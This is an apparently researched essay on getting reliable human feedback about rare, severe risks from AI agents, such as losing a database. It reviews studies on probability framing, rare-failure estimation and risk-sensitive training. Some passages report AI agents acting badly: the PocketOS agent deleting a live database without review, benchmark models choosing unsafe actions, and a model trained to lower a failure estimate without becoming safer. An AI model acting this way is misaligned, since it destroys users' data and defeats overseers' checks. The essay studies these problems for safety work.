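In *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks*, Heard and Rakow (2022) asked whether a graph still helps when the harm is frightening. Participants rated the danger of lung cancer from smoking and of a car crash from speeding. The figures were identical for the two dangers and showed only how many times higher the risk became with more exposure. People who relied on the figures should have raised their ratings equally for both.

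In the first study, 85 students saw the figures in graphs. Their ratings rose with the risk for both dangers, but less for cancer. The effect size for this difference, η², was 0.284. (η² is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that an effect explains once the other effects are set aside. Heard and Rakow call 0.176 large and 0.014 small.)

The second study divided 100 students and university staff among three formats. Some read one figure at a time in a sentence, while others saw all the figures in a table or a graph.

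| Format | Difference in sensitivity between cancer and crash (η²) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One written figure | 0.176 | 0.015 |
| Table | 0.095 | 0.097 |
| Graph | 0.014 | 0.499 |

A direct test found no reliable difference between the formats (p = 0.40), although the graph appeared to fix the problem. Each format had only about 33 people, so the study could have missed a real difference. The loss of sensitivity was also larger with the graphs in the first study than with the written figures in the second, although the researchers changed the graph's scale between the two. When they tried a different cancer and a different accident, they found no loss of sensitivity for a graph to fix.

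The evidence is slightly better that seeing several risk figures together helps people interpret them. The risk rose faster for heavier smokers, and people's ratings reflected this when they saw a table or a graph, but not when they saw one figure at a time (p = 0.049 for the difference between formats). The table worked about as well as the graph, so having other figures to compare may matter more than seeing them drawn. This fits Kunreuther and colleagues' finding that people need comparison scenarios to judge low probabilities.

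A table for the database example would have to show the actual probabilities, because "a hundred times safer" could describe a copy that cuts the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 or one that cuts it from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion. If the data is worth 200,000 minutes, the first copy is worth spending five minutes on because it saves about 20 minutes on average, while the second saves only about a second.

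### Adding up the risk over many runs

A developer can avoid having to explain a tiny probability by asking about so many runs that it is no longer tiny. The idea goes back to *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, a 1978 paper by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein. They calculated the one-in-three lifetime risk of serious injury mentioned earlier, and put the chance of a fatal accident at about 1 in 3.5 million per trip, or 1% over 50 years of driving.

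They gave 79 people, mostly students, either the single-trip figures or the lifetime figures. Only 10% of the single-trip group thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear one more often. In the single-trip group, 54% supported a law requiring seat belts or air bags, compared with 78% in the lifetime group.

But the two groups also read different advice. The single-trip group read that seat belts were "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that wearing them was "quite important". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the advice.

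Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials for Increasing Use*, followed this up in a study of 285 people, using prototype television and radio messages about lifetime risk. In the four groups that received one version of the message, between 11% and 24% of people reported wearing seat belts more often than before. The figure was 6% among those who received no message, but 14% among those who watched a film about drunk driving that never mentioned belts. Observers recorded a large increase in actual belt use during the study, but Schwalm and Slovic couldn't attribute it to any particular message.

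Six newer experiments by Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Howard Kunreuther tested the same idea with more encouraging results, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. A 1% annual chance of a flood, for example, is a 26% chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage. Seeing the risk over the longer period made people more willing to protect themselves, and the effect did not fade when they made the decision repeatedly.

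A seat-belt campaign succeeds if it makes people more cautious, but a rater of AI agents also has to recognise when a precaution is not worth taking. The seat-belt studies did not test that ability.

### The database over 50,000 runs

If losses are independent, the two database actions compare as follows:

| Runs | Chance of at least one loss, A | Chance of at least one loss, B | Average number of losses, A | Average number of losses, B | Time spent on copies, B |
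| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 5 min |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 50,000 min |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 4.9% | 5 | 0.05 | 250,000 min |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 100 | 1 | 5,000,000 min |

Most people can tell a 99.3% chance from a 4.9% chance, so the difference between the actions is obvious over 50,000 runs. But "at least one loss" can still mislead a careful rater because it leaves out the number of losses. A destroys five databases on average, which amounts to a million minutes, and B is better by 740,000 minutes. A rater who reads 99.3% as "we will lose a database" will compare a single loss of 200,000 minutes with 250,000 minutes of copying and choose A.

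The developer should therefore give the average number of losses as well, or instead. The number of runs also matters. Over 1,000,000 runs, both actions will probably destroy something, so a rater who notices only whether a loss is likely will again see little difference between them. Even a well-chosen number of runs may not be enough, as the 2,000-play policies in Perfors and Van Dam's gambles showed.

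### When pooling changes the question

Under expected utility, the better action for one run is also the better action for 50,000, provided that the harms add up. Some raters may reasonably deny that they do. With action B, 50,000 customers each lose five minutes. With action A, most customers lose nothing and about five lose their data. A rater might think that ruining five companies is worse than any number of short delays, even if A does less total harm when measured in minutes. That view is about how to share harm among people, which doesn't come up when the question is about one customer.

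A rater could also care about the single case for its own sake. A customer who is about to change one database wants to know whether it's worth taking five minutes today, and may consider the other 49,999 customers irrelevant. If the single and pooled answers differ, the developer can't assume that the pooled answer is correct. But for an agent that will serve all 50,000 customers, the pooled question describes the developer's choice.

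Independence is a more practical problem. Slovic and colleagues assumed that accidents strike trips at random, which is roughly true of drivers. Copies of an AI agent behave alike and may depend on the same hosting provider, so one flaw could affect all of them. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a flaw exists, and that it would destroy every database the agent changes directly. Each run still has a risk of 1 in 10,000, and the average over 50,000 runs is still five losses. But the chance of losing at least one database is 0.01%, compared with 99.3% if the runs were independent, and any loss would include all 50,000 databases.

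Pooling doesn't help here, because the rater still has to judge a tiny chance of something terrible. The average loss is still about five databases, but that describes the gamble poorly, because almost certainly none will be destroyed and there is a small chance that all of them will be. Real failures probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and a developer rarely knows where.

### Reaching one in a million in steps

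Another remedy avoids very small probabilities by linking several larger ones. Carthy, Chilton and colleagues (1998) developed this approach in *On the Contingent Valuation of Safety and the Safety of Contingent Valuation* to value road deaths. They wanted to split the trade-off between money and a risk of death into manageable steps.

Balmford, Bateman and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Statistical Life for Adults and Children*, explain how to value avoiding a death in two steps. The researcher first asks which is worse, some chance of an injury or some chance of death, and adjusts the chance of death until the two seem equally bad. The researcher then asks what the person would pay to avoid the injury if it were otherwise certain to happen. Suppose a 10% chance of the injury seems as bad as a 0.1% chance of death, and the person would pay £10,000 to avoid the injury. Death is then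 100 times as bad as the injury, so avoiding death is worth £1 million.

For the database, a developer could use delays as the intermediate harms. The first question asks what certain delay is as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of losing the data. If the rater answers 20,000 minutes, the next question asks what certain delay is as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of a 20,000-minute delay. A perfect rater would give these answers:

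| Step | Combined chance of losing the data | Equally bad certain delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 20,000 min |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 2,000 min |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 min |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 (action A) | 20 min |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 min |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 (action B) | 0.2 min |

The rater never has to imagine a chance smaller than 1 in 10. Multiplying the steps is valid if the rater's preferences satisfy the independence axiom, which lets the developer replace one harm with an equally bad one inside a larger gamble.

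The errors also multiply. If every answer is wrong by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the result after six steps is wrong by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11. If each answer is equally likely to be too high or too low, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error is a factor of about 2.7 (1.5 raised to the square root of 6).

Action A needs only four steps, so the same errors multiply to a factor of about 5 if they all go in the same direction, or typically 2.25 if they are independent. A factor of 5 is enough to make the label wrong. If the data is worth 200,000 minutes and the errors are all underestimates, A's risk would seem as bad as a 4-minute delay, and the rater would skip a copy worth making. If the data is worth 20,000 minutes and the errors are all overestimates, the risk would seem as bad as a 10-minute delay, and the rater would make a copy that isn't worth it. With independent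 errors, each of these mistakes would happen only 1 time in 16.

The errors are likely to go in the same direction, because one person answers every question. On Prelec's curve with a γ of 0.65, a 1 in 10 chance has a weight of about 18%, so each step overstates the harm by a factor of 1.8. A's risk looks about 10 times too bad after four steps, and B's looks 33 times too bad after six. These errors are far smaller than the factors of 145 and 4,000 for a rater who judges the same risks directly, but they would still lead to an unnecessary copy of the cheaper database unless the developer measured how the rater treats a 1 in 10 chance and corrected for it. That correction is at least feasible, because 1 in 10 is within the range that psychologists have studied.

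Balmford and colleagues tested whether the length of the chain matters. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 996 parents, comparing the usual chain with one that had an extra link between a minor and a major illness. Both chains should give the same value for preventing a death, but the researchers found anomalies and concluded that no robust method exists yet. They had also warned that a parent who gives extra weight to a child at every link would inflate the final value, because the links are multiplied together.

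The method has still influenced policy, as British government departments have used values based on the study by Carthy and colleagues in their cost-benefit analyses. Thomas and Waddington (2019) repeat an earlier criticism that the British value is unsubstantiated, while Balmford and colleagues note that the original researchers have strongly defended their work. If one intermediate injury can cause this much dispute, a chain of six for a database needs careful checking. A developer could ask some raters directly about a 1 in 100 chance and check whether their answers match those from two steps of 1 in 10.

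### Practice, numeracy and choosing raters

Some raters will struggle with any of these formats because they find the numbers hard. In Hammitt and Graham's survey, according to a paper in the Environmental Law Institute proceedings, 32% of respondents did not know that 5 in 100,000 is smaller than 1 in 10,000. The comparison is much easier when the second figure is written as 10 in 100,000. A developer should use the same denominator throughout a comparison, especially since switching between percentages and "1 in X" can greatly change people's answers.

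Numeracy, or skill with numbers, may also help people stay sensitive to probability when they are emotional. Heard and Rakow cite a 2016 study by Jakub Traczyk and Kamil Fulawka in which more numerate people were less likely to lose this sensitivity when something unrelated to the choice stirred their emotions. The protection may not apply to a frightening description of a lost database, because the description is related to the choice.

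A little practice doesn't seem to be enough. Balmford and colleagues gave 99 students warm-up questions about risk and diagrams of every probability, then asked them to value reductions in their chances of losing £75, having a stomach complaint or going temporarily blind. The students still had serious trouble giving consistent values. Practice on real runs is even less promising, since rare harm hardly ever appears in them. Training would have to use invented cases with known probabilities and losses, so that the developer can calculate the right answer and explain it.

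A developer could also use the same cases to choose raters. Ten questions about which of two risks is smaller would exclude nearly everyone who guesses, since a guesser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. But a rater can pass that test and still not know how long it is worth waiting to reduce a risk. For a harder test, the developer could ask how long the rater would wait to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of some loss and, much later, a 2 in 10,000 chance of the same loss. The second answer should be about twice the first, however bad the rater thinks the loss is. Choosing raters for this consistency is safer than choosing those who agree with the developer, because it doesn't exclude people for valuing data more or less highly. The raters who pass may still be better educated than the agent's users and have different priorities.

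None of these experiments tested a format on feedback for AI agents. The participants were mostly judging dangers to themselves, their families or their money, and they might take less care over a stranger's database. A developer could test the formats fairly easily by giving different raters the same pairs of actions in different formats. Half the pairs should involve data worth 200,000 minutes and half data worth 20,000, to catch any format that merely frightens raters into choosing the copy.

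## Asking people only how bad the harm is

Even when the question is clear, raters have to weigh a small probability. A developer could remove that task by asking them only how bad the harm would be, then multiplying their ratings by an estimate of its probability from another source.

### Severity from people, probability from elsewhere

For the database example, each action's reward would be:

reward = time saved − estimated probability of loss × judged loss

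Action A (the direct change) saves five minutes, and action B (making a copy first) saves none. The chance of losing the data is 0.0001 with A and 0.000001 with B. If raters judge the data to be worth 200,000 minutes, A scores 5 − 0.0001 × 200,000 = −15 and B scores −0.000001 × 200,000 = −0.2. B correctly scores 14.8 minutes higher, and no rater had to think about a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

The developer can find the judged loss by asking whether losing the data would be worse than a guaranteed delay, and then varying the length of the delay. If the judged loss is between five minutes and a million minutes, five error-free answers can narrow it to a range whose top is about 1.5 times its bottom. Delays have no upper limit, so this method avoids the ceiling of a rating scale. Raters who are insensitive to large numbers may still struggle to tell a 20,000-minute loss from a 200,000-minute one.

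The weak point is now the estimated probability. The table shows which action wins, and by how much, if the estimates for both actions are wrong by the same factor:

| Estimated probabilities | Data worth 200,000 min | Data worth 20,000 min |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | B by 14.8 min | A by 3.02 min |
| Ten times too low | A by 3.02 min (wrong) | A by 4.8 min |
| Ten times too high | B by 193 min | B by 14.8 min (wrong) |

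The right action still ranks first if the estimated probabilities are up to about 4 times too low for the more valuable data, or up to 2.5 times too high for the less valuable data. It is hard to estimate such small probabilities that accurately. But a rater who weights probabilities according to Prelec's curve in effect overstates A's risk 145-fold, so even a rough estimate could be an improvement.

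Mistakes are also easier to repair. A developer who discovers that the probability estimates were ten times too low can recalculate every reward without collecting new labels. This isn't possible with ordinary comparisons, because each label mixes probability with severity.

### Showing raters invented disasters

Raters can judge a harm more easily if they can see it, but real runs almost never contain one. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that generates artificial runs for people to judge. ReQueST first trains a model to predict how the environment responds to an agent's actions, then uses it to generate four kinds of runs: those whose reward is most uncertain, those the reward model scores highest (to expose undeserved high scores), those it scores lowest (to find dangerous behaviour), and those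 least like earlier examples. A user labels each step good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward model learns from the labels.

In one test, an agent trained in one corner of a map and then started from the opposite corner, near a trap. Agents that learned from feedback on ordinary runs had never encountered the trap, and 75% of their attempts failed. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. The researchers had arranged the map so that ordinary training would miss the danger, and a program gave the labels in place of human users.

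*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the same idea with people. The agent had to collect apples in a simulated arena while avoiding dangers such as falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the predictive model, and another 10 hours judging invented runs by drawing a curve between −1 and 1. In the version of the task with the edge, training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe incidents than with a standard method, and contractors' mistakes caused most of the rest.

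With this approach, a developer could show raters a ruined database without ruining one. But neither study measured how bad a harm was. Reddy and colleagues gave every unsafe step the same preset penalty, so losing data worth 20,000 minutes would count the same as losing data worth 200,000. The contractors' curves went no lower than −1. Reddy and colleagues note that a model that predicts amounts could replace their three categories.

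ReQueST doesn't solve the problem of probability either. The predictive model in the arena study learned from about 15,000 runs. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance per run would appear in that data 1.5 times on average, with a 22% chance of not appearing. The planner that Reddy and colleagues describe also scores only the average predicted state after each action, and the average result of a direct change is an almost perfectly intact database. This mattered little in their tests, because an agent that walks off an edge falls every time.

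### Labelling runs as catastrophic

In *Learning with Catastrophes*, Christiano (2016) asks for an even simpler judgment. A judge reads the record of a run and decides whether it is catastrophic, meaning so bad that it must not happen even once. The judge can also label invented records, so training can begin before the agent acts in the real world. In the ideal version, a program searches every situation the agent could face, adds any catastrophic run it finds to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeats until it finds no more. No program could finish that search, so Christiano suggests training a second AI system to look for situations in which the agent fails, though he doubts that this would be enough by itself.

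This scheme suits cases like the PocketOS deletion, which anyone can recognise as wrong without estimating a probability. The database example is harder, because Christiano assumes that at least one way of acting never leads to catastrophe in any circumstances. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that this assumption cannot hold if the judge looks only at outcomes and any outcome can happen. Actions A and B both sometimes lose the data, so judging by outcomes would forbid both.

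Christiano's own definition avoids this by requiring that the agent made a catastrophically bad decision. But the judge must then decide whether a direct change with a 1 in 10,000 risk counts as one, which depends on the probability of the harm as well as its severity. Christiano also warns that a powerful system could do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a human judge, and he wants people to judge such systems with the help of other AI.

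### Estimating how often a model fails

If raters judge only how bad a harm is, its probability has to come from another source. Running the agent until it fails takes too long, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the probability of rare failures from fewer runs.

One approach, importance sampling, makes failures more common on purpose and then corrects for it. Suppose the agent normally meets a situation x with probability p(x), and the developer generates it with probability q(x) instead. Then:

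P(failure) = average, over the generated situations, of [p(x)/q(x)] × (1 if the agent fails, 0 if it doesn't)

If the developer makes a dangerous situation 1,000 times as common as it really is, each failure in that situation counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Wu and Hilton tested this on three very small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often a particular token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's top choice on random inputs. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, and these were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs. Two versions of importance sampling did best, clearly beating ordinary sampling.

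They also tried a method that doesn't need to find any failures. It splits the model's internal state on each run into two parts, then combines parts from different runs as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the method was less accurate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that one reason it can go wrong is that it makes the parts uncorrelated but not necessarily independent.

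Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The rule is sensible for a developer who would rather waste some time making copies than lose databases.

Deleting a live database is much harder to study than producing one token, because it may take a long series of commands, each of which depends on the computer's earlier responses. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that developers could filter out a single bad token, and that the behaviours people worry about involve long outputs or interaction with the world.

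Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied larger models and more realistic failures. They started from the probability that a given request produces a bad response, which they call its elicitation probability. If n requests have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the model answers each one once, the chance of at least one bad response is:

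1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A few requests usually account for most of the risk. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability, Q, grows predictably with the number of requests, n, because −ln(−ln Q) is roughly linear in ln n. They fitted a line to the ten riskiest requests in a small test and extended it to a much larger number of requests.

The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological instructions to predict how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). That may be accurate enough to warn a developer of a danger, but in the database example an error of a factor of ten is enough to give the wrong label. The forecasts also assume that later requests come from the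 same distribution as the test requests.

Even so, knowing which requests are dangerous would be useful. If A's average risk of 1 in 10,000 came entirely from the 1 job in 1,000 that had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, the agent could make copies only for those jobs. That would take an average of 0.005 minutes per job instead of 5.

### Later methods and what they leave out

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research on rare failures as "still in its infancy". In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model and use its internal state to repeatedly shift effort toward unfinished responses that seem likely to end badly. They report more efficient and reliable estimates on safety tasks with both small and large models.

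*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates failures across a model's whole response and warns that importance sampling estimates can become very unstable if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of failure that the original model does produce. For example, a developer's sampler might find only the kinds of failure that make up a tenth of A's risk. Most estimates would then be about ten times too low, which is enough to make the agent stop copying valuable data.

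For a deletion, these methods estimate only the chance that the agent issues the delete command. As with near misses, the developer must separately estimate the chance that the command reaches the live data.

A developer can also use these methods to make a failure less likely. They can train the model on the inputs that importance sampling finds to cause failures, which Wu and Hilton describe as essentially adversarial training. Their other method might help even when no such input can be found, because the developer could train the model to lower the estimated probability of failure. This would still be risky with a poor estimator, because the model could learn to lower the estimate without becoming safer.

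### A separate model of harm

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead has raters compare responses separately on helpfulness and harm. It trains a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harm comparisons (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, 2026). It then trains the language model to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost below a limit.

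Asking people only how bad the harm is separates harm from helpfulness, but they still have to judge severity and probability together. To say whether a direct change or a copy is more harmful, they must weigh a large loss by its tiny chance of happening. The only improvement is that the five-minute delay no longer distracts them from the comparison.

The limit on average cost also doesn't account for whether a precaution is worth the time it takes. Suppose the cost model is perfect and the limit is an expected loss of one minute per job. If the data is worth 200,000 minutes, the agent may change only about 4% of databases without making a copy first, but even those should be copied. If the data is worth 20,000 minutes, the agent may change about 49% without a copy, so it copies the other 51%, even though none of those copies are worth the time.

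### The worst 1% of runs

An average can hide a rare disaster among thousands of good results, so some researchers train on the worst results instead. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average result in the worst fraction α of cases. With α at 1%, the worst 1% of direct changes includes every lost database, and those losses make up 1 in 100 of that group. A's expected loss therefore rises from 20 minutes to 2,000. With the five-minute delay included, the figures are:

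| | Action A | Action B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data worth 200,000 min, all runs | 20 min | 5.2 min |
| Data worth 200,000 min, worst 1% | 2,000 min | 25 min |
| Data worth 20,000 min, all runs | 2 min | 5.02 min |
| Data worth 20,000 min, worst 1% | 200 min | 7 min |

In this example, CVaR makes each rare loss count 100 times as much. This protects well against low estimates, as B would still win for the more valuable data even if both probabilities were nearly 400 times too low. But the agent would now copy any data worth more than 505 minutes, although copying is worth the time only for data worth more than 50,500 minutes. The developer's choice of α has lowered the threshold by a factor of 100, regardless of what the raters said about the loss.

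### Lower costs across the whole range

Chittepu and colleagues replace the limit on average cost with a condition based on stochastic dominance. Here, one distribution of costs dominates another if it is never more likely to exceed any given cost and is less likely to exceed at least one.

Dominance can't determine which action is better in the database example. If the delay counts, neither action dominates, because A has the better outcome in 9,999 of 10,000 runs and B has a far better outcome in nearly all the others. If only lost data counts, B dominates A even when the data is worth one minute.

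In training, Chittepu and colleagues use a looser condition. They sort the costs of the trained model and a reference model from lowest to highest, compare them rank by rank, and add up the gaps wherever the trained model's cost is lower. The total must reach a set amount, and increases in cost don't reduce it. So if the delay counted as a cost, an agent that used to make copies could meet the condition by no longer making them, since nearly every run would be five minutes shorter. The method allows adjustments such as putting all the weight on the 1% of runs with the highest costs, but that wouldn't prevent this, because A has the lower cost in 99% of those runs too. The weight would have to be on roughly the worst 1 run in 10,000.

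The method's responses to two collections of harmful prompts were less harmful than Safe RLHF's and about as helpful. But harmful text is harmful as soon as the model writes it, so these tests don't show how the method handles an action that usually turns out well.

### Which cases make up the tail?

The 2,000-minute figure assumes that the tail consists of different consequences of the same action. Methods for training language models often use a tail of different responses to the same prompt. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model on the lowest-reward responses to each prompt and let the user choose α after training. If an agent always responds with a direct change, all its responses get the same score, so the worst 1% score no lower than the rest. The objective then adds no caution, because the disaster happens after the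 reward model has scored the response.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) allows the tail to cover prompts, responses, groups of raters, or the rival responses that a model's answer must beat. A tail of raters gives weight to whoever objects most to an action, whether or not they understand the risk. When only one rater in ten notices the danger of a direct change, A and B tie, because neither action ever wins among the 10% of raters who like it least.

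*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) comes closer to covering the database example, because its tail consists of complete runs, including the random events that follow an action, and so can contain the lost databases. But errors in that tail can count up to 1/α times as much, or 100 times when α is 1%. Ni and Lai prove a limit on the agent's total loss when an adversary flips a limited number of labels, and part of that limit grows in proportion to the number of flips. If raters misjudge small risks throughout the data, the number of wrong labels grows with the number of runs, and the proof no longer guarantees that the agent's average loss will shrink.

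Choosing a different tail also can't restore a severity that the labels don't contain. If careless answers have reduced the learned loss of the database to 46 minutes, as in the earlier example, the average loss from A in the worst 1% of runs is only 0.46 minutes, and the agent still skips the five-minute copy. With α below about 0.09%, the agent would make the copy, but it would also copy data that really is worth only 46 minutes.

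### Language models as judges

A language model could estimate the missing probability, or replace the rater entirely. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) used a panel of language models to judge what other models do in risky situations. They stopped 157 recorded agent runs at critical points and asked 20 models for the next action. They also varied the situations one factor at a time: how intense the harm was, how many people or things it affected, how vulnerable they were, how much else depended on them, whether anyone could stop the action, and whether anyone could undo it.

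The most advanced models chose an unsafe action 5% to 7% of the time when there was a safe way to do the task, and 27% to 40% of the time when there wasn't. Removing the chance to review an action before it took effect turned 52.3% of previously safe choices into unsafe ones. The PocketOS deletion also took effect without anyone having the chance to review it.

The six features don't include the probability of harm. The judges also read an explanation of the risk in each case and labelled actions only as safe or unsafe, so they didn't have to work out how likely the harm was or how much time a precaution was worth. Shang and colleagues checked the judges against human labels, which is reasonable for obvious dangers, but when the probability of harm is tiny, the judges could agree with people because both make the same mistakes.

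A developer should test a language model judge on the same kind of invented cases as human raters, with known probabilities and losses. A judge that passes can multiply the numbers it is given, but the developer would need a separate test of whether it can estimate unstated risks.
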